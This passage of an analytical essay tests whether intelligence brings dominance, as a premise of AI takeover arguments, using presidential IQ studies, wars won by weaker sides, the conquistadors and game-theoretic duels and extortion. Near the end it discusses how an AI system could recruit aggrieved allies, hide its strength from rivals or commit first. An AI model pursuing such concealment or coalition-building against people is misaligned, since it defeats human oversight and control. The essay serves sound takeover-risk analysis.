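Intelligence may also help people use power they already have. *Intellectual Brilliance and Presidential Performance* (Simonton, 2018) reports a correlation of 0.31 to 0.34 between experts' ratings of American presidents and estimates of the presidents' IQs, which come mainly from accounts of how early they developed intellectually. The ratings correlate more strongly, at 0.56, with a broader quality that Simonton calls Intellectual Brilliance, which includes curiosity, inventiveness, wide interests and wisdom. John Quincy Adams had the highest estimated IQ, but experts usually rate him only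 slightly above average. Warren Harding scored lowest on Intellectual Brilliance and still won the presidency, when conditions favoured his party.

These correlations are weak evidence. Researchers had estimated IQs for only eight of the presidents, and Simonton filled in the rest statistically. Raters scored Intellectual Brilliance from anonymized extracts of biographies, but the biographers knew how each presidency had turned out and may have been more likely to call a successful president wise.

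### What a weak correlation implies

Suppose that ability and power correlate at 0.2 across the population and that both are normally distributed. A correlation of 0.2 is plausible, since Dal Bó and colleagues found a correlation of 0.17 between men's cognitive ability and their earnings relative to other men of the same age, education, industry and town.

Take a person three standard deviations above average in ability, which means an IQ of 145. People like this will on average be 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 standard deviations above the mean in power, with a spread of √(1 − 0.2²) ≈ 0.98 around that figure. The top 0.1% in power begins 3.09 standard deviations above the mean. The chance of getting there is therefore

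P = 1 − Φ((3.09 − 0.6) / 0.98) ≈ 0.0055

where Φ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given point. This person has about a 0.55% chance of reaching the top 0.1%. That is more than five times the chance of someone picked at random, but failure is still overwhelmingly likely.

In a country of ten million adults, about 13,500 people would have at least this much ability, and 10,000 would be in the top 0.1% in power. Only about 90 people would be in both groups, which is less than 1% of either group. The average ability of the powerful would be 0.67 standard deviations above the mean, almost exactly the figure for Swedish mayors.

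The results would be similar even if the correlation were much stronger. At a correlation of 0.5, the powerful would average 1.7 standard deviations above the mean in ability, roughly the edge of the top 5%, and the person with an IQ of 145 would still have only about a 3% chance of being one of them. Patel is therefore right that the most powerful people are not the most intelligent, but this would also be true if intelligence were a major cause of power.

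### Able people who do not seek power

One reply to Patel is that many intelligent people don't want power. A brilliant mathematician who never runs for office, for example, hasn't tried and failed to gain power. Arguments about AI takeover concern systems that do seek power, so the fairer comparison is with people who also seek it.

Adams and colleagues doubt that preferences can explain why so few able men reach the top. About 18,000 men had a better combination of the three traits than the median head of a large company, and had also chosen careers in management. That was more than a hundred times the number of men who headed large companies. But there were only about 150 such men, so nearly all the able managers had to miss out, however much ability counted. (If every Swede gained 15 IQ points overnight, the country would have no more top jobs than before.)

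Allowing for ambition may change less than the reply suggests. Suppose only one person in ten seeks power, nobody else obtains it, and ambition is equally common at every level of ability. An ambitious person with an IQ of 145 then has a 5.5% chance of reaching the top 0.1%, compared with 1% for the average ambitious person, so the advantage is as large as before. The data would understate the value of intelligence only if able people were less likely to seek power. Evidence from Sweden suggests they are more likely to, since local politicians there were cleverer than their fellow citizens even in parties with almost no chance of appointing a mayor, the main full-time job in local politics. Other countries and other routes to power may differ, and none of these studies measured ambition directly.

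### The narrow range of human ability

A stronger reply is that people are too alike for human careers to show what a very large lead in intelligence would do. A correlation tends to be weaker when the people in the sample differ less. Among professional basketball players, height is a poor predictor of who plays best, but a man 150 centimetres tall would have almost no chance of joining them. Bostrom makes a similar point about intelligence by comparing the ape Kanzi with the physicist Edward Witten. If fairly small changes to a brain separate the two, the differences among people may cover only a small part of the possible range.

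This reply is right that a correlation of 0.2 among people sets no upper limit on what a much more intelligent agent could do, but the correlation is also no evidence that such an agent would gain power. In the worked example, each standard deviation of ability adds 0.2 standard deviations of power on average. If that line continued, an agent 15 standard deviations above the human average in ability would typically fall just short of the top 0.1% in power, far from ruling the world. Nobody knows whether the line would continue. Near the top, it bends down in the Swedish earnings data and up in the Finnish data. It also isn't clear what 15 standard deviations would mean, since IQ scores only rank people against each other. The middle and strong versions of the claim are about gaps in intelligence far larger than any in these studies, so the studies can't settle them.

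Patel's objection concerns the kind of ability as well as the amount. He accepts that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has, but he argues that developers are making AI systems better at tasks like coding, and that excellence at such tasks isn't closely correlated with power among people. The Swedish leadership scores support him. Someone who defines intelligence as broadly as Carlsmith does, to include communication and cooperation, would reply that a system with a large lead in intelligence would also be better at winning trust. The two views could both be right, since they may apply to different systems.

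The authority argument is also weaker where the more intelligent side doesn't need the other's cooperation. Loggers, for example, have never needed gorillas to trust them in the way that presidents need soldiers and officials to obey them. How far Patel's argument applies to a machine therefore depends on how much the machine needs people to do for it.

### Returns to groups

Intelligence may bring more power to groups than to the individuals in them. Jones calls this the paradox of IQ in *Hive Mind* (2015). According to Quartz's *Having smart neighbors could mean a higher income for you*, one extra IQ point predicts about 1% more income for a person within a country, but a country whose average IQ is one point higher has about 6% more income per person. At those rates, a 15-point difference corresponds to about 16% more income for an individual and about 140% more income per person for a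 country.

Averaging across millions of people makes national correlations look stronger, because good and bad luck cancel out, but it wouldn't turn 1% into 6%. Jones attributes the gap instead to benefits that spread to other people. People with higher scores save more, which pays for machines that their neighbours also use, and they tend to cooperate more and to be better-informed voters. They also make fewer mistakes in work that one mistake can ruin. Suppose ten people must each complete a step without error to make a computer chip. If each succeeds 95% of the time, 60% of the chips will work. Replacing one of them with someone who succeeds 99% of the time raises this only to 62%, but replacing all ten raises it to 90%.

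Two bargaining experiments that Jones describes are especially relevant to dominance. In the first, students haggled over the price of tin, and those with higher scores on a business school admission test got no better prices. In the second, pairs negotiated a complicated contract between a shopping mall and a department store, and pairs with higher average scores found more ways to make the deal valuable for both sides. Intelligence helped people create more value to share, but it didn't help them take more from their opponent in the tin negotiation.

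The national figures are much less reliable than the Swedish conscription scores. Jones calls the IQ averages he used with Joel Schneider "rough estimates". The averages came from a collection by Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen, who in 2002 had test results for only 81 of their 185 countries and guessed the rest from neighbouring countries. Some of their samples were small or unrepresentative. In 2010 Jelte Wicherts and colleagues reviewed the studies from sub-Saharan Africa and put the average at about 80, compared with Lynn and Vanhanen's figure of below 70. Wicherts and colleagues also questioned whether the tests measured the same thing there as in Europe. An error of ten points would greatly affect a comparison in which each point is supposed to be worth 6% of income.

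International school tests offer better data and show a similar pattern. Eric Hanushek and Dennis Kimko found in 2000 that countries with higher mathematics and science scores grew much faster, while individuals with higher scores earned only slightly more. But they thought the comparison between countries probably overstated how much growth the skills caused. Wealth may also raise scores, and good government may improve both.

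Even if Jones is right about the cause, most of his evidence concerns prosperity rather than control over others. Singapore has some of the best test scores in the world and is very rich, but it doesn't rule Malaysia or Indonesia. Wealth can pay for armies and influence, so a more intelligent population might gain power indirectly if it spends the money that way and its opponents don't have other advantages.

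## Wars and conquests won by the weaker side

Wars between unequal sides can't directly test whether greater intelligence brings dominance, because there is no sound evidence that human groups differ in native intelligence. But groups do differ greatly in technology, organisation and knowledge, so their wars can show whether superior know-how and planning bring dominance. This is relevant because a more intelligent agent would probably get much of its power by acquiring better know-how and making better plans.

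### Two centuries of unequal wars

Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, examined 197 wars since 1800 in which one side was at least five times as strong as the other. He measured strength by multiplying a side's population by the size of its armed forces, and halved the stronger side's figure before comparing the two because large powers have commitments elsewhere.

Multiplying population by number of soldiers makes the gap sound larger than it is. A country with 3.2 times as many people and 3.2 times as many soldiers as its enemy qualifies, since 3.2 × 3.2 is about 10 and half of that is 5.

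Arreguín-Toft's 2005 book, also called *How the Weak Win Wars*, reports that the stronger side won 71.5% of such wars, but that its success rate fell with each half-century. The table also includes the 2001 article's data on the share of wars in which the two sides used opposite strategies.

| Period | Number of wars | Stronger side won | Opposite strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 88.2% | 5.9% |
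| 1850–1899 | 78 | 79.5% | 10.1% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 65.1% | 16.1% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 48.8% | 22.2% |

These figures slightly overstate how often the weak won, because Arreguín-Toft counts stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the strong. The Korean War, which ended close to where it began, is one example.

Arreguín-Toft explains the results by how the two sides' strategies interact. A direct strategy aims to destroy the enemy's ability to fight, usually by defeating its army. An indirect strategy aims mainly to break the enemy's will to fight. For a weak side this means guerrilla warfare, which avoids the open battles where, by Lanchester's square law, numbers count most. For a strong side it means what he calls barbarism, such as systematic attacks on civilians. The stronger side won 76% of the wars in which both sides used the same approach, but the weaker side won 63% of those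 in which the approaches differed. Wars in which the approaches differed also lasted longer, 4.9 years on average compared with 2.7, which gave people in the stronger country more time to turn against them.

The 63% figure comes from only 22 wars, of which the weaker side won 14. Some of the classifications are also debatable. Arreguín-Toft writes that he coded the American war in Vietnam as a clash of opposite approaches, but his appendix lists it among the wars where the approaches matched.

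Strategy can explain only a small part of the trend. If the weaker side had always won 24% of same-approach wars and 63% of opposite-approach wars, the growing share of opposite-approach wars would have raised its overall success rate from about 26% to 33%, but the rate actually rose from 12% to 51%. Adrien Schu points out in a review of the book (*How the Weak Win Wars*, French Ministry of Defence, 2013) that the weaker side also began to win more of the same-approach wars, from 7% in 1800–1849 to 32% after 1950.

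*Retribution Must Succeed Rebellion* (MacDonald 2013) argues that politics changed more than warfare did. Nineteenth-century empires had strong political will, local collaborators and little interference from other powers, and they could choose which rebellions to fight. Twentieth-century empires faced indifferent publics and hostile superpowers, and fewer local people would work with them. MacDonald covers only wars against rebels, but his explanation fits the trend better than Arreguín-Toft's, because these changes would help the weaker side whatever strategy it used.

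The political scientists Lindley and Schildkraut found that states that started wars won more than 70% of them before 1900 but a far smaller share afterwards. Twentieth-century governments had larger planning staffs and more information than their predecessors, but these advantages did not offset whatever caused the decline.

Arreguín-Toft's measure of strength leaves out technology, training and leadership, so his "weak" winners include some of the more capable armies. Japan was weaker by his measure when it defeated China in 1895, and so was Israel in 1967, although both had better-trained and better-organised forces than their opponents. In those wars, superior know-how overcame a disadvantage in numbers, as the middle version of the claim predicts. In Vietnam, however, the side with fewer people and worse technology won.

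### Vietnam

In 1965 the United States had about 194 million people and 2.5 million troops, while North Vietnam had 19 million people and 256,000 troops. Arreguín-Toft calculates that, with allies included, the American side was about 53 times as strong. It also had far better aircraft and artillery.

American leaders expected North Vietnam to stop supporting the guerrillas in South Vietnam once the war became painful enough. They bombed the North from 1965 to 1968, but the bombing strengthened the North Vietnamese people's resolve and did not change their leaders' aims. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, concluded in 1967 that reaching North Vietnam's breaking point would take something close to genocide. About 58,000 Americans died in the war, while the Vietnamese government later estimated that the communist side, with a far smaller population than the United States, had lost 1.1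 million fighters.

The guerrillas also had better local knowledge. Sympathetic villagers gave them food, recruits and information. The guerrillas could also hide in the forests or across the border. American troops often couldn't find them and relied heavily on shells and bombs, which killed many civilians and turned others against the Americans. US Marines did better when they worked with village volunteers to protect one settlement at a time, but this was slow.

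Both sides in the Vietnam War learned from their mistakes. After losing a series of large battles, North Vietnamese commanders told their troops to get so close to the Americans that aircraft and artillery couldn't fire safely. They also put more of their resources into guerrilla warfare. The Americans responded with the Phoenix programme, which gathered intelligence to find and kill guerrilla leaders. Arreguín-Toft judges that the Americans had defeated the North militarily by 1969. The North's leaders then reduced the fighting and waited, because they expected American public opinion to force a withdrawal. American troops left in 1973, and the North conquered the South two years later.

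Schu objects that this account undermines Arreguín-Toft's theory, because it makes the result depend on which side was willing to continue, not on whose strategy worked. He seems to be right, and the war better fits an older theory, Andrew Mack's 1975 argument that big nations lose small wars because only the weaker side is fighting for survival. Arreguín-Toft replies that the United States cared a great deal about Vietnam and limited its effort mainly because it feared war with China. That may be true, but the North was prepared to lose far more people than the United States was.

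A more ruthless power might have won the Vietnam War, since the United States had the weapons to destroy North Vietnam and chose not to. Russia overcame Muslim fighters in the Caucasus in 1859 after cutting down most of the Chechen forests that sheltered them. But Arreguín-Toft argues that brutality tends to fail when the aim is lasting political control. French forces used torture to win the Battle of Algiers in 1957, but the torture increased opposition to the war in France and Algeria, and Algeria became independent in 1962.

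### The Mongol conquest of Song China

North Vietnam drove out a more advanced power but gained no control over it, whereas the Mongols conquered one, Song China. The Song had printed books, paper money, gunpowder weapons and probably more than 50 million people. The Mongols numbered perhaps a million when Genghis Khan united them in 1206. His grandson Kublai completed the conquest in 1279.

Mongol armies relied on cavalry, which was much less useful against Song China, a country protected by rivers and walled cities. Kublai therefore needed a navy, and he got one largely from the Chinese. According to HistoryNet, he captured 146 Song warships in 1265. He later ordered captured Chinese shipyards to build 5,000 more, while Chinese defectors trained 70,000 Mongols to fight on water.

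The most important siege was at Xiangyang and Fancheng, twin cities on the Han River that guarded the route to the Yangtze. De Re Militari's *The Mongol Siege of Xiangyang and Fan-ch’eng and the Song military* describes how the commander Shi Shu arrived with reinforcements, almost all of them Chinese infantry. He had his men build 500 river junks, and the besiegers built two forts downstream to stop the Song navy from bringing help.

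The cities still held out for about five years. Kublai then brought in engineers from the Muslim world. Their catapults needed only ten men to throw a stone of up to 200 pounds, according to a University of Washington teaching page. Xiangyang surrendered in 1273, and its commander, Lü Wenhuan, joined the Mongols and helped persuade other Song garrisons to give up.

By this time the Mongols were no longer a small power. They ruled northern China, Central Asia and Persia, and could draw on soldiers and experts from all three. Their own strengths were cavalry, command and using what foreigners knew. The Song's lead in technology gave them little protection because much of it depended on the skills of shipbuilders and soldiers whom an enemy could capture or hire.

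Foreign expertise did not always bring victory. Kublai also sent ships and crews from China and Korea to invade Japan in 1274 and 1281, and both invasions failed, partly because of storms.

### Three small forces that seized large territories

In his 2020 talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo uses three conquests to argue that an AI system starting out in a laboratory, with hardly any money, would not need almost godlike abilities to take over. Many people assume it would, because they think it would have to become stronger than the rest of the world combined.

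Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell in 1521. Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually commanded about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, took several of the main ports around the Indian Ocean within a few years.

All three had better weapons than most of their opponents, but not overwhelmingly powerful ones. The Spaniards' guns took about two minutes to reload, and many of the men swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and nearly as good. From their equipment alone, Kokotajlo would have expected the conquerors to beat a force perhaps ten times their size, but he estimates that they defeated empires about ten thousand times their size.

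He explains the difference by calling military takeover "a diplomatic process" of persuading people to obey. The conquerors could win one battle, gain allies, and use those allies in the next, so they did not have to defeat everyone at once.

If this process doubled a small army after every victory, the army would be about a thousand times as large after ten. But it would have to win all ten battles, or at least survive any defeats. With a 90% chance of winning each battle, its chance of winning ten in a row would be about 35%, and with a 70% chance it would be less than 3%. The famous conquerors were therefore probably lucky as well as skilful. Others failed badly. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into the interior of Florida in 1528, and only four members of the expedition eventually reached Mexico City.

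Kokotajlo thinks the Spaniards' experience was also a large advantage. In *predictions questions about conquistadors*, he predicted what he would find in William Prescott's nineteenth-century history of the two conquests, then read it and scored his predictions. Afterwards, he thought horses had mattered more than armour or guns. He also thought the small warships that the Spaniards built on the lake around Tenochtitlan were important, and perhaps necessary, to Cortés's victory.

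Pizarro had asked Cortés for advice, but the Incas knew nothing of what had happened to the Aztecs. Atahualpa let the Spaniards march past his defences and came to meet them with unarmed followers. After the Spaniards seized him, his subjects kept obeying his orders, so his captors could use his authority.

Kokotajlo suggests that the Aztecs would probably have crushed Cortés if they had been able to watch the Spaniards in the Caribbean for the previous twenty years. If he is right, much of the Spanish advantage was knowledge that the Aztecs had no way of getting, and the Spaniards could have won without being better at reasoning. In that case, his argument about AI depends on intelligence being a good substitute for experience.

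### Disease, allies and existing divisions

Many historians give the conquerors much less credit. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 and killed the Aztec ruler Cuitláhuac and much of Tenochtitlan's population before the final siege. An epidemic, probably also smallpox, seems to have killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac and his heir a few years before Pizarro arrived. Two of the emperor's other sons then fought a civil war, which one of them, Atahualpa, had only just won when the Spanish invaded.

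Kokotajlo answers that disease killed the Spaniards' native allies too, and that the Spaniards would have been hugely outnumbered even if it had killed 90% of their opponents. Odds of 10,000 to 1 would still have been 1,000 to 1. But this assumes that a society that loses 90% of its people keeps 10% of its power. It may keep much less, because the dead include commanders and officials, and the survivors may not agree on who replaces them.

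Albuquerque is a better example for Kokotajlo in that disease did not help him, but he also conquered much less. J. C. Sharman argues in *Empires of the Weak* (2019) that the Portuguese held ports and sea routes but remained a minor power compared with the empires on land. Albuquerque failed to take Aden in 1513, and a Chinese fleet drove Portuguese ships away from the coast near Guangzhou in 1521.

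Cortés's army was also much larger than its Spanish contingent, and Kokotajlo himself estimates that 98% of it was native allies. Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) describes a region of mutually hostile peoples who looked for allies against one another and especially against the strongest local power. The city-state of Tlaxcala, for example, had been at war with the Aztecs for decades. After the conquest, the Spaniards ruled largely through local nobles and the existing system of tribute. They had far more trouble with the Maya, who had no single emperor to capture, and the last independent Maya kingdom fell only in 1697.

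The written record may also make the Spaniards look cleverer than they were. Gardiner notes in *The Aztec Empire* that Spanish accounts portrayed the local people as childlike and the conquest as a just war. Writers who wanted to give that impression had little reason to record how shrewdly the Spaniards' local allies bargained.

Kokotajlo replies that recruiting allies is part of the skill of conquest. The Spaniards were divided too. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force that came to arrest him, and Pizarro's followers fought a civil war against each other. Yet no Aztec or Inca ruler won by turning one group of Spaniards against another.

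This is a good answer to the claim that Cortés got his allies by mere luck, but it overlooks that the Tlaxcalans were also recruiting him. They gained a powerful partner against their worst enemy and received privileges under Spanish rule. By 1521 their plan had worked about as well as Cortés's. Spain became dominant over the following decades partly because epidemics kept killing native people and ships kept bringing more Spaniards, neither of which Cortés had planned.

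The conquests show that a small force can win without starting out stronger than everyone else combined. That weakens one reason to think a quick AI takeover would require the strong version of the claim, because a system that began without allies might gain them along the way. It would need to find groups with serious grievances and offer them something, as Cortés did in Tlaxcala. Its opponents, though, could learn from what happened to the Aztecs and the Incas.

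## Strategic situations in which the better reasoner loses

Cortés found allies because many peoples wanted help against the Aztecs, the strongest power in their region. An agent's success often depends on how others respond to it, and an ability can provoke responses that leave its owner worse off. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, provides exact examples for testing the weak version of the claim.

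### The three-way duel

Alice, Bob and Charles fight a duel with pistols, and each wants to be the only survivor. They fire one at a time, in that order, for as many rounds as it takes. Alice hits her target one time in three, Bob two times in three, and Charles never misses. In *Quantum two and three person duels*, Flitney and Abbott work out what each duellist should do.

Bob and Charles will fire at each other, because each would rather face Alice at the end. Alice therefore does best to fire her first shot into the air. Two times in three, Bob then kills Charles, and Alice has the first shot in a duel with Bob. She hits at once with probability 1/3, and with probability 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9 they both miss and start again, so she wins this duel with probability (1/3) / (1 − 2/9) = 3/7. One time in three, Bob misses, Charles kills him, and Alice gets a single shot at Charles before he kills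 her. Her overall chance of survival is

2/3 × 3/7 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 25/63

or about 40%. Bob's chance is 24/63 (38%) and Charles's is only 14/63 (22%), so the worst shot is the most likely to survive and the best shot is the least likely.

If Alice fired at Charles instead, her chance would fall to 31%, because Bob would have the next shot at her if she hit. Firing at Bob would lower it further, to 26%, because if she hit him, Charles would certainly kill her next.

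Marksmanship can stand for any ability that makes a player dangerous. *Truels, or the survival of the weakest* treats it as a player's general ability, and Toral notes in *Distribution of winners in truel games* that the contest need not be violent. Three firms deciding whose customers to go after face a similar problem. The three-way duel shows that people who recognise a dangerous rival tend to attack that rival first. It doesn't show that poor reasoning helps, since Alice has to reason well to see that she should miss.

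Practising would even lower Alice's chance of survival. Suppose she learned to hit nine times in ten, and the others knew it. Charles would now rather kill her than Bob, so she would do best to fire at Charles immediately instead of wasting her shot. Even then, she would survive only about 28% of the time, while Bob, now the worst shot, would survive 69% of the time.

The result depends on the rules. If Charles fired first, he would kill Bob and then survive Alice's one shot with probability 2/3. If each shooter were chosen at random and everyone aimed at their strongest opponent, Charles would be most likely to survive, at 37.5%. But with hit rates of 50%, 80% and 100% under the same random rule, the perfect shooter would again come last, at 29%, and the worst shooter first, at 36%.

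A defender of the strong version of the claim could reply that a superintelligent machine would make sure it fired first. If Charles had the first turn and could shoot both opponents on that turn, he would be certain to survive. The lesson of the duel therefore applies to an agent whose rivals recognise the danger while they can still act on it.

### Prediction and commitment in chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each chooses to swerve or go straight. The table ranks the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the first driver's payoff first.

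| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| First driver swerves | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| First driver goes straight | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the second driver can perfectly predict what the first will do, and then makes the best choice for himself. If the first driver knows this, she will go straight. He will foresee it and swerve, because 2 is better than 1, and she will get her best outcome. *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves* (Brams, 1983) explains that the predictor's disadvantage requires both that he can foresee the other player's choice and that the other player knows he can.

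Predicting an opponent's choice can hurt the predictor even when the predictions are imperfect. In *Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games*, Brams and Kilgour (2017) calculate how accurate a prediction must be before it changes the opponent's choice, and their method also works for chicken. Suppose a crash is worth −100 to each driver, and the second driver predicts correctly with probability *p*. The first driver expects 4*p* − 100(1 − *p*) from going straight and 2*p* + 3(1 − *p*) from swerving, so she goes straight only if *p* is above about 98%. If the second driver is right 95% of the time, she swerves and he averages 3.95. Raising his accuracy to 99% makes her go straight, which lowers his average to 0.98.

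The economist Thomas Schelling studied the opposite tactic, giving up one's own freedom to choose. If a driver in a game of chicken rips off the steering wheel in full view of the other driver, only the other driver can still swerve and prevent a crash. *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2005* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2005) states the general result that a party can strengthen its position by "overtly worsening its own options". The tactic works only if the opponent understands what has happened and can still respond, so it fails if the other driver is too drunk to notice, and both drivers die if they do it at the same moment.

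This trap is unusual, though. Brams counts 78 games in which two players each have two choices and rank the four outcomes without ties, and only six of them, including chicken, contain it. Brams and Kilgour identify eight other games in which accurate prediction leads to an outcome that is best or second best for both players.

One of those eight is their model of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The Soviet Union could withdraw its missiles from Cuba or keep them there, and the United States could blockade the island or bomb the missiles. Brams and Kilgour argue that the Americans preferred a blockade if the Soviets withdrew the missiles and an air strike if they kept them. The better the Americans were at predicting the Soviet choice, the more likely keeping the missiles was to bring an air strike, so the Soviets did better to withdraw them. Foresight helped the Americans because their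 best response to defiance was to punish it, whereas the predictor's best response to defiance in chicken is to give in.

The figure of six in 78 is only a rough guide, because nobody knows how often real conflicts resemble each type. It is clearer that foresight is not a disadvantage when one side's gain is always the other's loss. Gilboa and Samet's *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality* examined repeated games between a perfectly rational player and one limited to the strategies of a simple machine. In some games the simple player could "blackmail" the rational one, who had nothing to gain from resisting. But when the players' interests were completely opposed, the rational player could hold the simple one to the minimum it could guarantee itself. Go is a contest of this kind. Weak programs have beaten strong Go programs, but they did so by exploiting mistakes in the strong programs' play,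 not because foresight put those programs at a disadvantage.

### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Most relationships involve many encounters, and game theorists often study these with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, a player always scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but players who keep meeting can reward cooperation and punish defection.

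Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered that one player can force the other to accept an unfair share of the benefits. Their extortioner needs to remember only the previous round. In one example, she cooperates with probability 11/13 if both players cooperated last time, 1/2 if only she did and 7/26 if only her opponent did, and she never cooperates after both have defected. Over a long game, these numbers guarantee that

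(her average score − 1) = 3 × (his average score − 1)

whatever he does. If he always cooperates, she defects in about four rounds out of eleven, and she averages 3.73 points to his 1.91. If he always defects, they both get 1.

An extortioner following a simple fixed rule can exploit a skilled learner, because whenever the learner raises his own score, he raises hers by three times as much. Press and Dyson simulated opponents who kept making small changes that raised their own scores, and all of them ended up cooperating fully. Remembering more of the past would not have helped them, because any strategy with a longer memory gets the same result against the extortioner as some strategy that remembers one round.

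A player who realises that the extortioner could change her rule has a reason to refuse. Defecting lowers his score by 0.91 points per round and hers by 2.73, which may persuade her to offer better terms. But Press and Dyson point out that if she has fixed her strategy and "gone to lunch", he loses points without getting better terms. Her advantage would then come from commitment, as in chicken.

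Experiments with people have given mixed results. In the first published test, by Christian Hilbe and colleagues, generous strategies did better than extortionate ones against human players. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) reports the reverse, and suggests that Hilbe's participants may have had too little time to learn that giving in earned them more.

A strategy that wins its matches can still die out. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (Adami and Hintze, 2012) examines a coercive strategy, closely related to extortion, that holds every opponent's average to 2 points. Its opponent, Pavlov, repeats its last move if that went well and switches if it went badly. The coercive player wins every long match between them, with about 2.45 points to Pavlov's 2. But two Pavlov players cooperate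 and get 3 points each, while two coercive players hold each other to 2.

If a fraction *x* of a large population is coercive and everyone meets at random, coercive players average 2*x* + 2.45(1 − *x*) and Pavlov players average 2*x* + 3(1 − *x*). Pavlov players average more for any *x* below 1, so if higher scorers leave more offspring, the coercive strategy disappears. Adami and Hintze confirmed this in simulations with 1,024 players. When they let strategies mutate, an all-coercive population evolved into ordinary cooperators or defectors, depending on the mutation rate.

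Coercive players don't even win all their matches. Against someone who always defects, the same strategy averages 0.75 points and the defector gets 2.

True extortioners have an even bigger problem with each other, since two of them end up defecting forever and getting 1 point each. In a population of people who always cooperate, the extortioners described above would spread at first, because they get 3.73 points against a cooperator, while cooperators get 3 with each other. They would stop spreading at four-ninths of the population, where they would meet each other often enough to bring their average score down to the cooperators' level. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stewart 2013) found that related strategies that forgive defectors do best in all but the smallest populations.

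The exception for small populations matters for the question of dominance. A player in a large population can prosper without beating anyone, by doing well with many partners, but when there are only two players and each wants to be ahead of the other, only winning the match counts. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* describes an experiment in which extortion withstood opponents' attempts to punish it when players earned a bonus for being ahead. A struggle between two sides for lasting control resembles that experiment more than it resembles an evolving population. Adami and Hintze's result is therefore better evidence about how an aggressive agent would fare among many others, including copies of itself, than about a contest between one machine and humanity.

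### Whether evolution favours better reasoners

The strategies in those models are fixed rules, so we can learn little about reasoning from their success. Other models include players who differ in how well they reason about each other.

Stahl (1993), in *Evolution of Smartₙ Players*, modeled a population with several levels of reasoning. Players at the lowest level make a fixed, inherited choice, and players at higher levels work out the best response to those below them. A player whose inherited choice happens to be right does just as well as one who worked it out, so the clever players cannot drive out the lucky ones. If thinking takes energy, as it does in animals, the lucky ones do slightly better. If each group starts as half of the population and the clever players leave 1% fewer descendants than the lucky ones in each generation, the clever players would make up less than 1% of the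 population after 500 generations.

*On the Evolution of Optimizing Behavior* (1992) shows that players who each period choose the best response to what others did in the previous one need not eliminate players who inherit an inferior strategy. One difficulty is that the optimising players are always responding to the past. If every driver in a city takes the road that was empty yesterday, that road will be jammed today.

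Stahl's lucky players rely on the right choice staying the same. Robalino and Robson (2014), in *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication*, built a model in which the right choice keeps changing. In the simplest version, one player chooses left or right, and a second player then picks one of the two outcomes on that side. Suppose the first player's best and worst outcomes are on the left, and two middling ones are on the right. She should go left only if the second player prefers her best outcome to her worst. If she knows nothing about his preferences, she might as well choose at random.

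Naive players in this model treat every new combination of outcomes as a new problem. Sophisticated players watch what others choose, learn what they prefer, and apply that knowledge to combinations they have never seen. Learning preferences requires much less experience. With ten possible outcomes, the second player has 45 pairs to rank, but there are 10,000 possible games. With 100 outcomes, there are 4,950 pairs and 100 million games.

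In Robalino and Robson's model, new outcomes keep being added and more successful strategies spread. When novelty arrives at an intermediate rate, sophisticated players who learn what others want and act on it correctly take over the entire population. This holds even if sophistication itself slightly reduces a player's success, and even if naive players respond perfectly the second time they meet a situation. Nobody can keep up if novelty arrives too fast, and if it arrives too slowly, naive players may do just as well because they have already seen nearly everything. Similarly, quick learners among the captive-raised pheasants in Devon gained little from feeders that never moved.

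A vervet monkey whose group is losing a fight with another group sometimes gives the alarm call for a leopard, and all the monkeys scatter. It may have made the call by accident once and found that it worked. But if it understands that other monkeys fear leopards, it could use that knowledge in situations where it has never tried the trick.

Robalino and Robson's model is good evidence for the weak version of the claim in changing conditions, and competition over new technology seems likely to involve plenty of novelty. However, the model leaves out the danger of being known as clever, which appears in the duel and chicken. Each player is one of a great many and meets opponents at random, so a sophisticated player can benefit from predicting others without anyone responding to its individual reputation. The model also measures success by how far a way of thinking spreads, not by control over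 rivals.

### Hiding strength, committing and finding allies

Foreseeing the danger in these examples is not enough by itself to avoid it. Charles knows exactly what Alice and Bob will do and still dies 78% of the time. A highly intelligent agent could also hide its strength, commit itself before its opponent does, or form a coalition. Each method depends on conditions that intelligence can influence but doesn't guarantee.

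Concealment can work very well. If Alice and Bob believed that Charles couldn't hit anything, they would fire at each other, and he would survive with probability 25/27 (about 93%). A driver who can secretly predict the other's choice is also safe from the paradox of omniscience, since an opponent who doesn't know about the prediction can't exploit it. But concealment works only if rivals have no good way to test the agent and the agent can wait to use its ability. Charles needs his skill only once or twice, at the end. An agent that has to use its abilities every day to earn money or win arguments will gradually reveal them, and one that always pretends to be ordinary gives up most of the benefit of being clever.

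Commitment works if the agent acts first, the others can see that it can't back out, and they can still change course. A more intelligent agent may well find such a move sooner, but it may also be less believable, because others will suspect that it has kept a way to back out. Foresight doesn't help against an opponent who has already committed. *Outlearning extortioners* examines "unbending" strategies, in which a player does not adapt to an extortioner. This protects the weaker party, because an extortioner who is learning does better by becoming fair.

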